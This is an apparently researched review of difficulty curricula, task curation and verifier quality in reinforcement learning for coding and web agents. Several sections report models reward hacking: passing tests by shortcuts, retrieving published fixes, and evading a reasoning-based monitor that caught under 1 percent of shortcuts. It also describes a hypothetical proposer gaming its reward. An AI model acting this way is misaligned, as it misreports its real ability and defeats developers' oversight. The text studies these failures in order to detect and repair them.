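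Wei and colleagues give a more fundamental reason why self-play could stop working. In chess, a player can win only by playing well, but a proposer can earn its full reward while teaching the learner little or nothing. It could keep writing longer multiplications, choosing the length at which the learner succeeds as often as the reward requires. The learner would get better only at multiplication. A proposer that controls the tests could even write one that passes at random with the probability that earns the most reward. These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues do not report that their model found them. They recommend basing the problems on large and varied real code and limiting how far the proposer moves from its original instructions.

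Training can also stall on long tasks because the learner almost never finishes one. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) adds checks on subtasks, so partly successful attempts earn some reward. By the end of training, about 22 percent of attempts earned nothing, compared with 39 percent without the checks. The method beat an earlier self-play system, Self-Challenging Agents, by 18.7 points on ALFWorld. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, it led by 6.2 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 7.7 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Both the proposer and the learner were larger in the second case, so comparing the two does not show what a stronger proposer alone would add.

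In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) study the extreme case, in which the learner solves none of the problems that matter. Their method, SOAR, starts with mathematics problems that the model failed on all 128 attempts. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 128 only 8 percent of the time.

In SOAR, a teacher model writes new problems for a student to train on, and is rewarded for how much the student improves on a subset of the hard problems. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* contrasts this with proxy rewards that do not measure the student's progress. A teacher that only wrote longer multiplications would get no reward unless they helped the student with the hard problems. The teacher does not need to solve the hard problems itself. The drawback is that SOAR needs a lot of computing, because the student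 has to train on a set of problems before the teacher can be rewarded, and that training would take especially long with agents.

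## Problems that are hard for the wrong reasons

A problem that a learner always fails may be very hard, or it may be broken and give no reward for correct work. A curator that looks for low pass rates collects both kinds.

Some problems leave out a requirement. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a task whose description covers one fault in a mathematics library. The original code change fixed three faults and the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two. Other problems have tests that are too strict. In a second example, the tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

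The environment can also make a task look artificially hard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training the language model Beam, lists inaccessible websites, overly strict time or memory limits, and sandbox problems among the causes. Finally, the reference answer may be wrong. If the answer key for an arithmetic problem gives 41 and the true answer is 42, the learner is rewarded only for answering 41. Verifiers can also mishandle a correct reference. Du and colleagues found that about 2.5 percent of the software tasks they inspected applied the reference solution incorrectly.

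### How defects collect at the hard end

Suppose that 50 tasks in a pool of 1,000, or 5 percent, are broken and that no model ever solves them. If a filter keeps only the hardest 100 tasks, all 50 broken ones stay in, so half of the filtered pool is broken. If it keeps the hardest 200, the broken share is 25 percent. In general, if a share b of the pool is broken and the filter keeps a share f that includes every broken task, the broken share afterwards is b/f.

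Training also raises the share of broken tasks among the learner's failures, even without a filter. If the learner at first fails 250 of the 1,000 tasks every time, the 50 broken ones are a fifth of its failures. As it learns to solve the valid tasks, it keeps failing the broken ones, so they make up half of its failures when only 100 remain.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this concentration in SWE-Gym, a training set of repair tasks from GitHub. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined every check in the tests that fail before a fix and must pass after it. If either model suspected that a check might reject a correct fix, both wrote alternative fixes that followed the task description and ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a reasonable alternative and no change to the description could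 repair the task.

The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74 percent of those it never solved were flawed, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. The models judged whether an alternative fix was reasonable, and two of the researchers, who had not seen the verdicts, both agreed with only 33 of 45 suspicions. But human labels from an earlier study show a similar contrast, 61 percent against 21 percent. When the team added the missing requirement to the description, the base model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight. In one task, they rose from zero to seven after the team added a single sentence.

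Benchmark tasks can also be hard because they are flawed. OpenAI audited the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had serious flaws, although three experts had reviewed every task before its release. This means that at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark is seriously flawed. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated the share at 5 to 10 percent, after finding 14 invalid tasks among 40 that the five leading systems had all failed.

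### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and later in 2026 it audited that benchmark as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Two reviews then went through these:

- AI agents investigated each task inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This mostly automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark.
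- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the suspect tasks, so neither figure includes any defects among the other 445. The reviews differed most on how many tasks had tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents.

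The 30 percent comes from SWE-bench Pro, which is a benchmark, so it is not an estimate for any developer's training tasks. But training sets built from the same kind of material may be no better. Before any repairs, Zhang and colleagues found that 55 percent of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks they judged had tests that reject correct fixes.

Models had meanwhile reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 70 percent, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes are due to weak tests, and others are probably due to models knowing the published fix.

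### Tasks that a shortcut can pass

Other tasks have the opposite defect, in that an agent can pass them without doing what they ask. Exploiting this is called *reward hacking*. If a few attempts find the shortcut and most fail, a curator may think the task has the ideal difficulty. GRPO then strongly reinforces the shortcut, as it does any rare success.

Wrong solutions also pass when the agent isn't trying to cheat. One patch in SWE-Gym passed every test although it ignored an argument that the function was supposed to use. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests on audited tasks and found that 26.1 percent broke something that had worked before.

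In other audits, researchers told a model to attack the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found wrong patches that passed the tests on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on 4 of 16 from R2E-Gym, a training set. With only 16 tasks, the true rate for R2E-Gym could be anywhere from 7 to 52 percent. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models found shortcuts in 409 of 1,860 command-line tasks, or 22 percent. These rates measure how many tasks are open to a deliberate attack, not how often a model in training will cheat.

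Even with sound tests, a model can take shortcuts if the environment reveals the answer. In some of Composer 2.5's feature-deletion tasks, leftover files contained traces of the deleted code. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents and reports that the workarounds became more sophisticated as the model improved.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured a related problem in Cursor's own benchmark runs. Under standard conditions, an agent could search the web and the repository's history, either of which might contain the published fix. Stricter conditions removed the history and blocked network access except to install software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent, and that of Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

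An auditing agent judged that 63 percent of Opus 4.8's successful runs had retrieved the fix. Those runs account for about 55 points of its score, but the score fell by only 14 points under the strict conditions, so the model could evidently solve most of the same tasks without looking up the answer. Some of that drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the web. Still, the difference between the two Opus models suggests a risk in using strong curators, because a more capable model may be more likely to pass a task by a shortcut and so certify it as solvable. GPT models generally showed smaller gaps, so capability is not the only factor.

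### Asking stronger models to check the problems

The two-model selection rule treats a success by the stronger model as proof that a problem is solvable. Such a success shows that the tests can be passed, but it is weaker evidence that the problem is fair to the learner. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description does not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A learner without that memory would have to guess the parameter.

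A task can be flawed even if the base model sometimes solves it. Zhang and colleagues traced how flawed tasks affect training. Flawed tasks that the base model never solved took up 11 percent of the attempts but almost never produced an informative group, so they wasted computing without teaching the learner anything false. Flawed tasks that it sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the informative groups. In those groups, the reward can depend on whether a correct fix happens to match a detail that the description left out.

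Replacing the never-solved tasks therefore removed the less harmful defects. It did not raise the learner's scores, but the replacement tasks were also easier, which complicates the comparison. Auditing the tests did raise scores. Averaged over three seeds, learners trained on 512 audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than learners trained on 512 original tasks of matched difficulty.

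Review by several models can catch more than review by one, but the tests also have to be run. Rajan had a model write new tests to block wrong patches, and a judge decided by majority vote over three readings whether they would work. The judge approved repairs to 10 of 11 weak tasks. Rajan then added a step that ran each new test on the correct solution before the judge saw it, and 65 of 105 tests failed. Some called code in a way that could not work, and others expected the opposite of what the function is meant to do. With this step alone, only 3 of the 11 repairs succeeded, but 9 did when the model could also try again after a failure.

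People can do this work carefully, but slowly. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks for Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, and that the rate of wrongly accepted solutions was 81 percent lower than on SWE-bench Pro. At 40 hours each, the 45,320 environments in OpenSWE would take about 1.8 million hours.

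### Watching attempts and repairing verifiers

Some flaws in a problem show up only in a solver's attempts at it. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, a judge inspects a solver's attempts at each new coding environment, partly to check that failures come from difficulty rather than a broken environment. Monitoring can continue during training, and Beam's developers removed tasks when a run revealed new reward hacks.

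Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, compared several responses to a detected shortcut. They trained Qwen3-4B on 256 software repositories with known weaknesses in their verifiers. The model had first imitated 11,000 example attempts, 3,000 of which used shortcuts, so it probably cheated more readily than an ordinary learner. The last column gives the share of 120 new tasks that it genuinely solved at least once in eight attempts. Before the training on these repositories, the share was 24.2 percent.

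| Response to a suspected shortcut | Training attempts that cheated | Tasks left | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 256 | 21.7% |
| Penalty, based on the model's reasoning and code | 39.6% | 256 | 24.2% |
| Penalty, based on running the code | 0.14% | 256 | 38.3% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 5 | 21.7% |
| Ignore the attempt | 0.23% | 256 | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 256 | 46.7% |

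The penalty based on reasoning failed because the monitor recognised fewer than 1 percent of the shortcuts after step 67. Penalties based on what the code did when it ran were much harder to evade.

In the repair method, a suspicious attempt keeps its reward, so the learner gains nothing at that step by hiding what it did. A second model then proposes a change to the environment. The system accepts the change only if the task description and existing tests stay intact, the shortcut no longer works, and known good solutions still pass. It also tries each accepted repair on similar repositories. Repair had the best result, but it beat ignoring suspicious attempts by only eight of the 120 tasks. The published uncertainty covers differences between tasks, not between training runs.

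Cognition uses similar methods in production. Pan and colleagues write that the data pipeline for SWE-1.7 ran automated tests on each task and hardened tasks against reward hacking. For SWE-2, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) describes a cycle in which earlier checkpoints of the model repeatedly hardened the verifiers, while the number of environments tripled. Earlier checkpoints are a sensible choice because they are likely to find the same shortcuts as the model being trained, but they may miss those that only a more capable version would discover. Lu and colleagues make the same point about hardening done entirely before training.

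The benefit of this work is hard to separate from other changes. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) attributes most of the improvement in its reinforcement learning to better and more diverse tasks, but does not separately report the effect of its audit of instructions, environments and verifiers. Zhang and colleagues isolated one kind of hardening by adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. The learner's scores on new tasks did not change detectably, but the other three quarters still passed, so more thorough hardening might have had an effect.

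### What strict filters throw away

In the invented pool, the hardest 100 tasks include 50 broken ones and 50 valid ones. Suppose a stronger model solves 30 of the valid tasks. A solvability filter would then leave 30 tasks, all valid if the model took no shortcuts, but it would discard 20 valid tasks that are probably among the hardest. An audit that catches 90 percent of the broken tasks and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the valid ones would leave 45 valid tasks and 5 broken ones. Which is better depends on how much harm the 5 broken tasks do and how much the learner could gain from the 15 additional valid ones.

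SWE-Gym shows that the discarded tasks can be useful. Of the 77 never-solved tasks in Zhang and colleagues' original sample, 20 were not flawed. During training, the model began to earn rewards on the tasks that the audit had kept, while the flawed ones stayed unsolved. The audited collection contains 138 tasks that the base model never solved, and filtering by that model's pass rate would have dropped them all.

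In *LEGO-RL*, Du and colleagues discarded nearly 15,800 tasks because the screening model failed all four of its attempts. If even a tenth of these were valid, the filter removed about 1,580 valid, hard tasks, more than half the number it kept (2,699).

An even stricter rule is to remove a task whenever a detector flags an attempt. Lu and colleagues argue that learners turn to shortcuts earliest on hard tasks, where honest successes are scarce, so this rule removes the hard tasks first. False alarms then remove easier ones. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest successes, a task that the learner solves honestly 16 times per visit has a 15 percent chance of removal on each visit and a 55 percent chance over five visits.

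Repair avoids some of this loss, and in *GRADUS* most of the tasks it recovered were difficult. But repair often fails. Zhang and colleagues made 588 attempts to repair SWE-Gym descriptions, and only 184 passed a second audit without giving away the solution. They removed the other tasks.

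## Whether difficulty curricula improve agents in controlled comparisons

Screening, writing and repairing problems takes compute that a developer could instead use for more training on randomly drawn problems. A curriculum is worthwhile only if it beats that alternative. A fair test trains the same learner with and without the curriculum, using the same number of rollouts for each version. It also counts the curator's compute, draws the baseline's problems uniformly from the same pool, repeats the training with several random seeds, and measures success on tasks that neither version practised. Hardly any studies of multi-step agents do all of this.

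### How a weak comparison can create a gain

Many papers compare an agent after training with the same agent before training. The difference reflects the whole effect of training, and much of it would probably have appeared with random problems too.

Comparing methods by the number of updates can leave out the extra rollouts that a strict filter needs, as in Bae and colleagues' test of a narrow band of pass rates. Curricula with the same number of tasks can also contain different amounts of data. When Ping and colleagues compared two proposers, the airline curricula had almost the same number of tasks, but the stronger proposer's curriculum contained 8,468 separate steps to imitate, while the other contained 6,848.

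A curriculum that uses fewer problems needs a control for the amount of data. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained a small model on the three easiest of five levels of mathematics problems. This model did better on level 4 than one trained on all five levels. A third model, trained on a random sample the same size as the easy set, did worse than both, so the gain did not come from using less data.

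The money and compute that a curator uses are easy to overlook because they are often spent before the run starts. OpenSWE's screening cost $576,000. In *LEGO-RL*, screening took four attempts at each of 21,681 tasks, for a total of 86,724 attempts, or 32 for every task kept. The comparison pool held only 951 random tasks. With the attempts used for screening, the learner could have tried about 10,800 more unscreened tasks at eight attempts each.

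A proposer gives the learner problems matched to its level and also more of them. Comparing it with a baseline that repeats the old problems cannot separate the effect of matching from the effect of quantity. The baseline should receive the same number of new problems, written without regard to the learner's results. For curators that only select problems, Pappalardo and colleagues provide a good example. Within each comparison, all their methods used the same learner and training protocol, and one baseline was their own method with both kinds of forecast removed.

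Chance can also produce a gain. Suppose the final scores of identical training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a curriculum has no effect. With one run of each, the curriculum will come out at least 3 points ahead 14 percent of the time. With three runs of each, this will happen 3 percent of the time. The best of ten such runs lies about 3 points above the average, so a team that tries ten versions of its own method and one of the baseline will probably find an apparent improvement. Stopping training early adds more noise. *WebGym* (2026), which trained a web agent by reinforcement learning, reports that runs could differ greatly at the start but converged after 24,000 attempts.

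A curriculum determines which tasks the learner practises most, so a test on those tasks partly measures how much the learner has practised them. Testing on new tasks avoids this problem, but agent benchmarks are often small. At a success rate of 40 percent, a test with 165 tasks has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points.

### New web tasks made from failures

An early curriculum for language-model agents came from Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*. Their learners worked in WebArena, a test environment whose websites include a shop, a forum, a map and a code-hosting service. Only about 1,000 training tasks with solutions were available, so GPT-4o wrote more. The learner first imitated the existing solutions and then went through eight phases of reinforcement learning:

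1. GPT-4o wrote new tasks, using tasks that the learner had failed as examples.
2. A critic, which is a network that predicts the learner's success, scored each task from its starting page. Tasks with scores between 0.05 and 0.75 stayed.
3. GPT-4o removed tasks that the websites could not support. The process continued until 500 tasks remained.
4. The learner attempted them, and a judge model with 8 billion parameters decided which attempts succeeded. The judge was right about 80 percent of the time.
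5. The learner trained on these attempts and on stored successes from earlier phases, with a penalty for drifting from the previous phase's policy.

Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on 165 test tasks rose from 4.8 to 42.4 percent. Imitation alone had brought it to 20.6 percent. DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, reached 30.3 percent, but it used a different training algorithm as well as a fixed set of tasks. Two other baselines trained only on the attempts from the first phase, so they had far less data.

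The most informative comparison keeps the rest of the method but reuses the first phase's tasks in every phase. This version finished roughly 8 to 10 points below the full one. However, it trained on 500 different tasks, compared with about 4,000 for the full version. GPT-4o was also instructed to write tasks that were similar in difficulty to the examples but more diverse. Much of the gain may come from variety, and a control with 4,000 tasks written without reference to the learner's failures would have helped settle this.

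The gain itself is probably real. Qi and colleagues repeated the full method with four seeds, and its final accuracy stayed above every baseline's. Accuracy was also similar across three different sets of instructions for writing tasks, at 42.4, 40.6 and 43.6 percent. The result also matters for the argument about ceilings, because GPT-4o, which wrote the tasks, solved only 13.9 percent of the test when given a simple prompt.

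### A growing limit on the number of turns

*AgentGym-RL* (2025) changes how many turns the learner gets per attempt instead of changing the problem. Its method, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it at set points in training, without a curator model. This is meant to let the learner master short, direct solutions before it has room to explore.

The paper trained Qwen2.5-7B in five environments, with and without the growing limit. These are the success rates in percent, and the published percentages imply the numbers of tasks in the last column:

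| Environment | Ordinary training | Growing limit | Additional tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 22.0 | 26.0 | 2 of 50 |
| Search questions | 34.0 | 38.3 | 17 of 400 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 89.0 | 91.0 | 2 of 100 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 92.2 | 96.7 | 4 of 90 |
| SciWorld (simulated science) | 50.5 | 57.0 | 13 of 200 |

If the method had no effect, all five differences would favour it only about 3 percent of the time. But no single difference is convincing, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between seeds. It also gives conflicting scores for the baseline, an ordinary learner, with 89 and 83 percent on TextCraft and 22 and 16 percent on WebArena. With the lower scores, the method's gains would be 8 and 10 points instead of 2 and 4. If the conflicting scores come from separate runs, the variation between runs is larger than the gains in the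 table.

Another comparison on the search questions better isolates the effect of the schedule. The learner improved quickly and then collapsed with a fixed limit of ten turns, while a fixed limit of five led to steady improvement that levelled off. The growing limit avoided both problems, and its short early attempts took less computing.

Raising the turn limit indefinitely is unlikely to help. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that on the AppWorld and BFCL v3 benchmarks, the benefit of more turns levelled off beyond a point that depended on the task. It replaces the fixed schedule with a controller that adjusts the limit during training. The limit settled in the same range whether it started too high or too low.

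### A curriculum that helped only weaker learners

The most thorough test with agents produced a partly negative result. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) ran 1,370 training configurations that varied ten settings, including whether to use a curriculum. The curriculum sampled tasks more often when the learner's success rate on them was close to a chosen target. The learner, Llama-3.1-8B, started reinforcement learning either directly or after a shorter or longer period of imitating a 70-billion-parameter model.

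Vattikonda and colleagues drew a random sample of their runs and recorded the settings of the best one. They repeated this 1,000 times and corrected for having tried some settings more often than others. This estimates whether a curriculum belongs in the best combination of settings, and how certain that is. Comparing two averages would be misleading because the best value for one setting can depend on the other nine.

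The curriculum helped when the learner started directly with reinforcement learning, but hurt when the learner had first been trained by imitation. Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that a learner trained by imitation already does well on easy tasks, and that the curriculum then makes it train too much on hard ones.

Direct reinforcement learning was also the weaker approach. On new versions of the training tasks in MiniWoB++, a set of short web exercises, it scored 43.5 percent, while imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored 67.2 percent. On WorkArena, which simulates office work, the scores were 8.0 and 35.4 percent. The curriculum therefore helped most with an approach that a developer with good demonstrations would avoid.

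Dropping attempts with zero advantage, however, improved training in most settings. Removing data the learner cannot learn from seems safer than steering training towards a particular success rate.

In *WebRL*, the curriculum helped even after imitation. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o kept adding new tasks there, whereas Vattikonda and colleagues' curriculum only changed how often existing tasks were used. The experiments also used different training algorithms, and the later study tested only short tasks, whose best solutions take two to five steps in MiniWoB++ and three to ten in WorkArena. Its 1,370 runs cover only a small part of the possible combinations of training settings, so a curriculum might help in one that wasn't tested.

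### Ordering demonstrations by length

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a curriculum to imitation learning for software repair. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B learned from about 18,000 attempts by a much larger model. Attempts of up to 50 turns counted as easy, 50 to 70 as medium and 70 to 100 as hard. Training started with the easy attempts and added the medium and hard ones in two later stages, keeping the earlier data.

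Tao and colleagues measured the effect with and without *error masking*, which stops the learner from imitating steps that caused an error. The figures are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

| Learner | Error masking | No curriculum | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | No | 39.4 | 40.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | 41.8 | 42.2 |
| 32 billion parameters | No | 48.8 | 50.4 |
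| 32 billion parameters | Yes | 51.8 | 52.6 |

All four differences are positive, but the two for the full method amount to only two and four of the 500 tasks. Error masking added 2 to 3 points, and the dataset itself raised the larger learner from 23.2 to 48.8 percent. Keeping the easy attempts in every stage may also have changed how often the learner saw them, so the order may not have caused the differences.

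Tao and colleagues also tried a curriculum based on difficulty ratings from a model trained on 1,500 human labels. It scored 0.5 points lower than the curriculum based on length, a difference about as large as the curriculum's whole effect on the smaller learner.

A small effect is not surprising here, because a learner that imitates gets a signal from every demonstration, however hard the task.

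### Scheduling across several kinds of task

Developers often train one model on mathematics, programming and other subjects together, and must decide how to divide the rollouts among them. *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical rule to make this choice. The experiments include programming, but every task requires only a single written response, so the results provide little evidence about agents. The study is useful mainly for its unusually careful comparison.

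Self-Evolving Curriculum favours categories with large advantages. Yu and colleagues point out that a category can keep producing large advantages after the learner has stopped improving on it. Their rule therefore gives each category the value

u = a(1 + g),

where a is the average absolute advantage over recent steps and g measures recent progress. To find g, the system fits a straight line to the category's recent rewards and divides its slope by the sum of the absolute slopes of all categories. Suppose two categories both have a = 0.8, and rewards are rising in one as fast as they are falling in the other. Then g is +0.5 and −0.5, and the values are 1.2 and 0.4. The system keeps an uncertain estimate of each value, draws a random number from each estimate, and picks the category with the highest draw. Categories with few recent samples have wider estimates, so they still get some practice.

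Yu and colleagues gave each method the same number of training steps and averaged the results over three seeds:

| Tasks and learner | Random sampling | Best earlier curriculum | *PAC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.255 | 0.267 | 0.302 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.331 | 0.340 | 0.369 |
| Mixed subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.487 | 0.517 |
| Mixed subjects, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.556 | 0.589 | 0.600 |

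The standard deviations are between 0.009 and 0.015, so most of the gains are larger than the noise. One baseline looks suspicious, because with random sampling the 32-billion-parameter learner scored 0.648 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, lower than the 7-billion-parameter learner (0.727) and far below the other 32-billion-parameter runs (0.82 to 0.83). If it had scored 0.82, the gain over random sampling in the last row would shrink from 4.4 points to about 2.5.

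In an ablation with the 7-billion-parameter learner, removing the progress term lowered the average on mixed subjects from 0.517 to about 0.472. Removing the advantages instead lowered it to about 0.502. Yu and colleagues warn that training agents on long tasks with sparse or noisy rewards may require a more robust way to estimate progress.

*PAC* also reached the other methods' final scores sooner. On the puzzles, with the smaller learner, it matched Self-Evolving Curriculum's final average after about 170 steps, while Self-Evolving Curriculum needed about 225. Some experiments that found no effect could have missed a difference in learning speed. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* fixed the number of training steps in each phase and acknowledges that a curriculum might affect how fast a model learns instead of its final score. It also tested only fixed schedules, so its result is not evidence against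 curricula that adapt to the learner.

### Forgetting solved problems

An agent that stops practicing solved problems can get worse at them, because training on new problems changes weights that it also uses for the old ones. A curriculum that never returns to the old problems will not reveal this decline.

With GRPO, returning to old problems helps only once the learner starts failing some of them, because a problem it still solves every time produces no advantages. If the pass rate falls from 1 to 0.95, a group of eight attempts has a 34 percent chance of containing a failure, and the resulting update pushes the learner back towards its earlier behaviour. Including a small share of old problems therefore both detects forgetting and corrects it. For agents, this takes a lot of compute, because most of the rollouts show no change.

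*WebRL* reduces forgetting by storing successful attempts and training on them again. In each phase, the system uses the learner's previous version to measure how predictable the stored actions are, and reuses those that are neither very familiar nor very surprising. Without the stored attempts, the final score was only about 25 percent, lower than without the curriculum. Forgetting may not explain the whole drop, because the stored attempts also supplied up to twice as much training data as the new ones. Even with them, performance on the map website rose and then fell as the learner improved on the shop and its management system.

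*AdaCuRL* (2025) sorts problems into buckets by difficulty and adds the next bucket to the training set when the learner's average reward is high enough, while keeping the earlier buckets. A version that trained only on the newest bucket did worse, as did one that followed a fixed schedule. Removing the penalty for drifting from a reference model also reduced performance substantially, probably because the learner overfitted to the simple problems it kept seeing.

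In Yu and colleagues' mixed-subject experiment, the 7-billion-parameter learner scored 0.851 on logic with Self-Evolving Curriculum, compared with 0.640 under random sampling. But on the 500 mathematics problems it scored only 0.535 with the curriculum, compared with 0.727 under random sampling. The learner may have lost mathematical skill, or it may have had too little practice to gain any. Determining which happened requires its mathematics score from before training.

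A small example comes from Li, in *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a Stanford student project from 2026. Li trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles with three or four numbers. An adaptive curriculum gave each puzzle it had already tried a weight of 0.05 + p(1 − p), which is highest at a pass rate of 50 percent. A fixed curriculum used only the easier puzzles for the first half of training and all the puzzles afterwards. These are the shares of correct answers:

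| Training | Three numbers | Four numbers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.742 | 0.334 | 0.530 |
| Easy puzzles first, then all | 0.768 | 0.373 | 0.562 |
| Adaptive curriculum | 0.549 | 0.248 | 0.393 |

Li attributes the fall in accuracy from 0.742 to 0.549 to forgetting, since the adaptive curriculum gives little weight to puzzles the learner has solved. That explanation is doubtful because accuracy also fell on the harder puzzles, which should have received more practice. Untried puzzles also had a weight of 4, while the others had at most 0.30, and the run drew only 12,800 puzzles. If the pool was much larger than that, the curriculum would rarely have returned to any puzzle, and its choices would have been close to random. The project used one seed and 50 test puzzles, so chance could also explain the fall.

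### The comparisons side by side

Yang and colleagues surveyed reinforcement learning for language models and found little evidence comparing exploration methods, which they consider to include curricula, with one another. The table lists the closest available comparison for each study. Gains are in percentage points unless otherwise noted, and their sizes are not comparable across rows because the tests differ.

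| Study | Learner | Curator | Baseline | Gain | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, *WebRL* | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o and a critic | First-phase tasks repeated | About 8 to 10 | Eight times as many different tasks |
| *AgentGym-RL* | Qwen2.5-7B | Schedule of turn limits | No schedule | 2 to 6.5 | Conflicting baseline scores |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Rule using success rates | No curriculum | Positive without imitation, negative after it | Incomplete search of settings |
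| Tao and colleagues, *SWE-Lego* | Qwen3-8B and 32B | Length of demonstrations | No ordering | 0.4 and 0.8 | Gains of two and four tasks |
| Yu and colleagues, *PAC* | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | Rule using advantages and progress | Random sampling | 3.8 to 8.2 | Single responses, no agents |
| Du and colleagues, *LEGO-RL* | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B | Random unscreened tasks | Improvement instead of none | Cost of screening |
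| Fu and colleagues, OpenSWE | Qwen2.5-32B and 72B | GLM-4.7 | None without the filter | Unknown | Filter not isolated |
| Huang and colleagues, *EnvHarness* | Qwen3-8B-Base | Unnamed designer model | Original environments | 6.5 on familiar ALFWorld tasks, −0.8 on unfamiliar | One seed |
| Guo and colleagues, *GenEnv* | Qwen2.5-7B | Trained simulator | Untrained simulator | 12.3 percent, relative | Training may change more than difficulty |
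| Ping and colleagues, *GRADUS* | Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-235B as proposer | 14 | More and better demonstrations |
| Liang and colleagues, *SWE-growth* | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Self-play with a teacher | Self-play alone | 2.6 | Teacher also supplies repairs to imitate |
| Li and colleagues, GSM8K bands | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rule using pass rates | All problems | 1.5 | Single responses, no agents |
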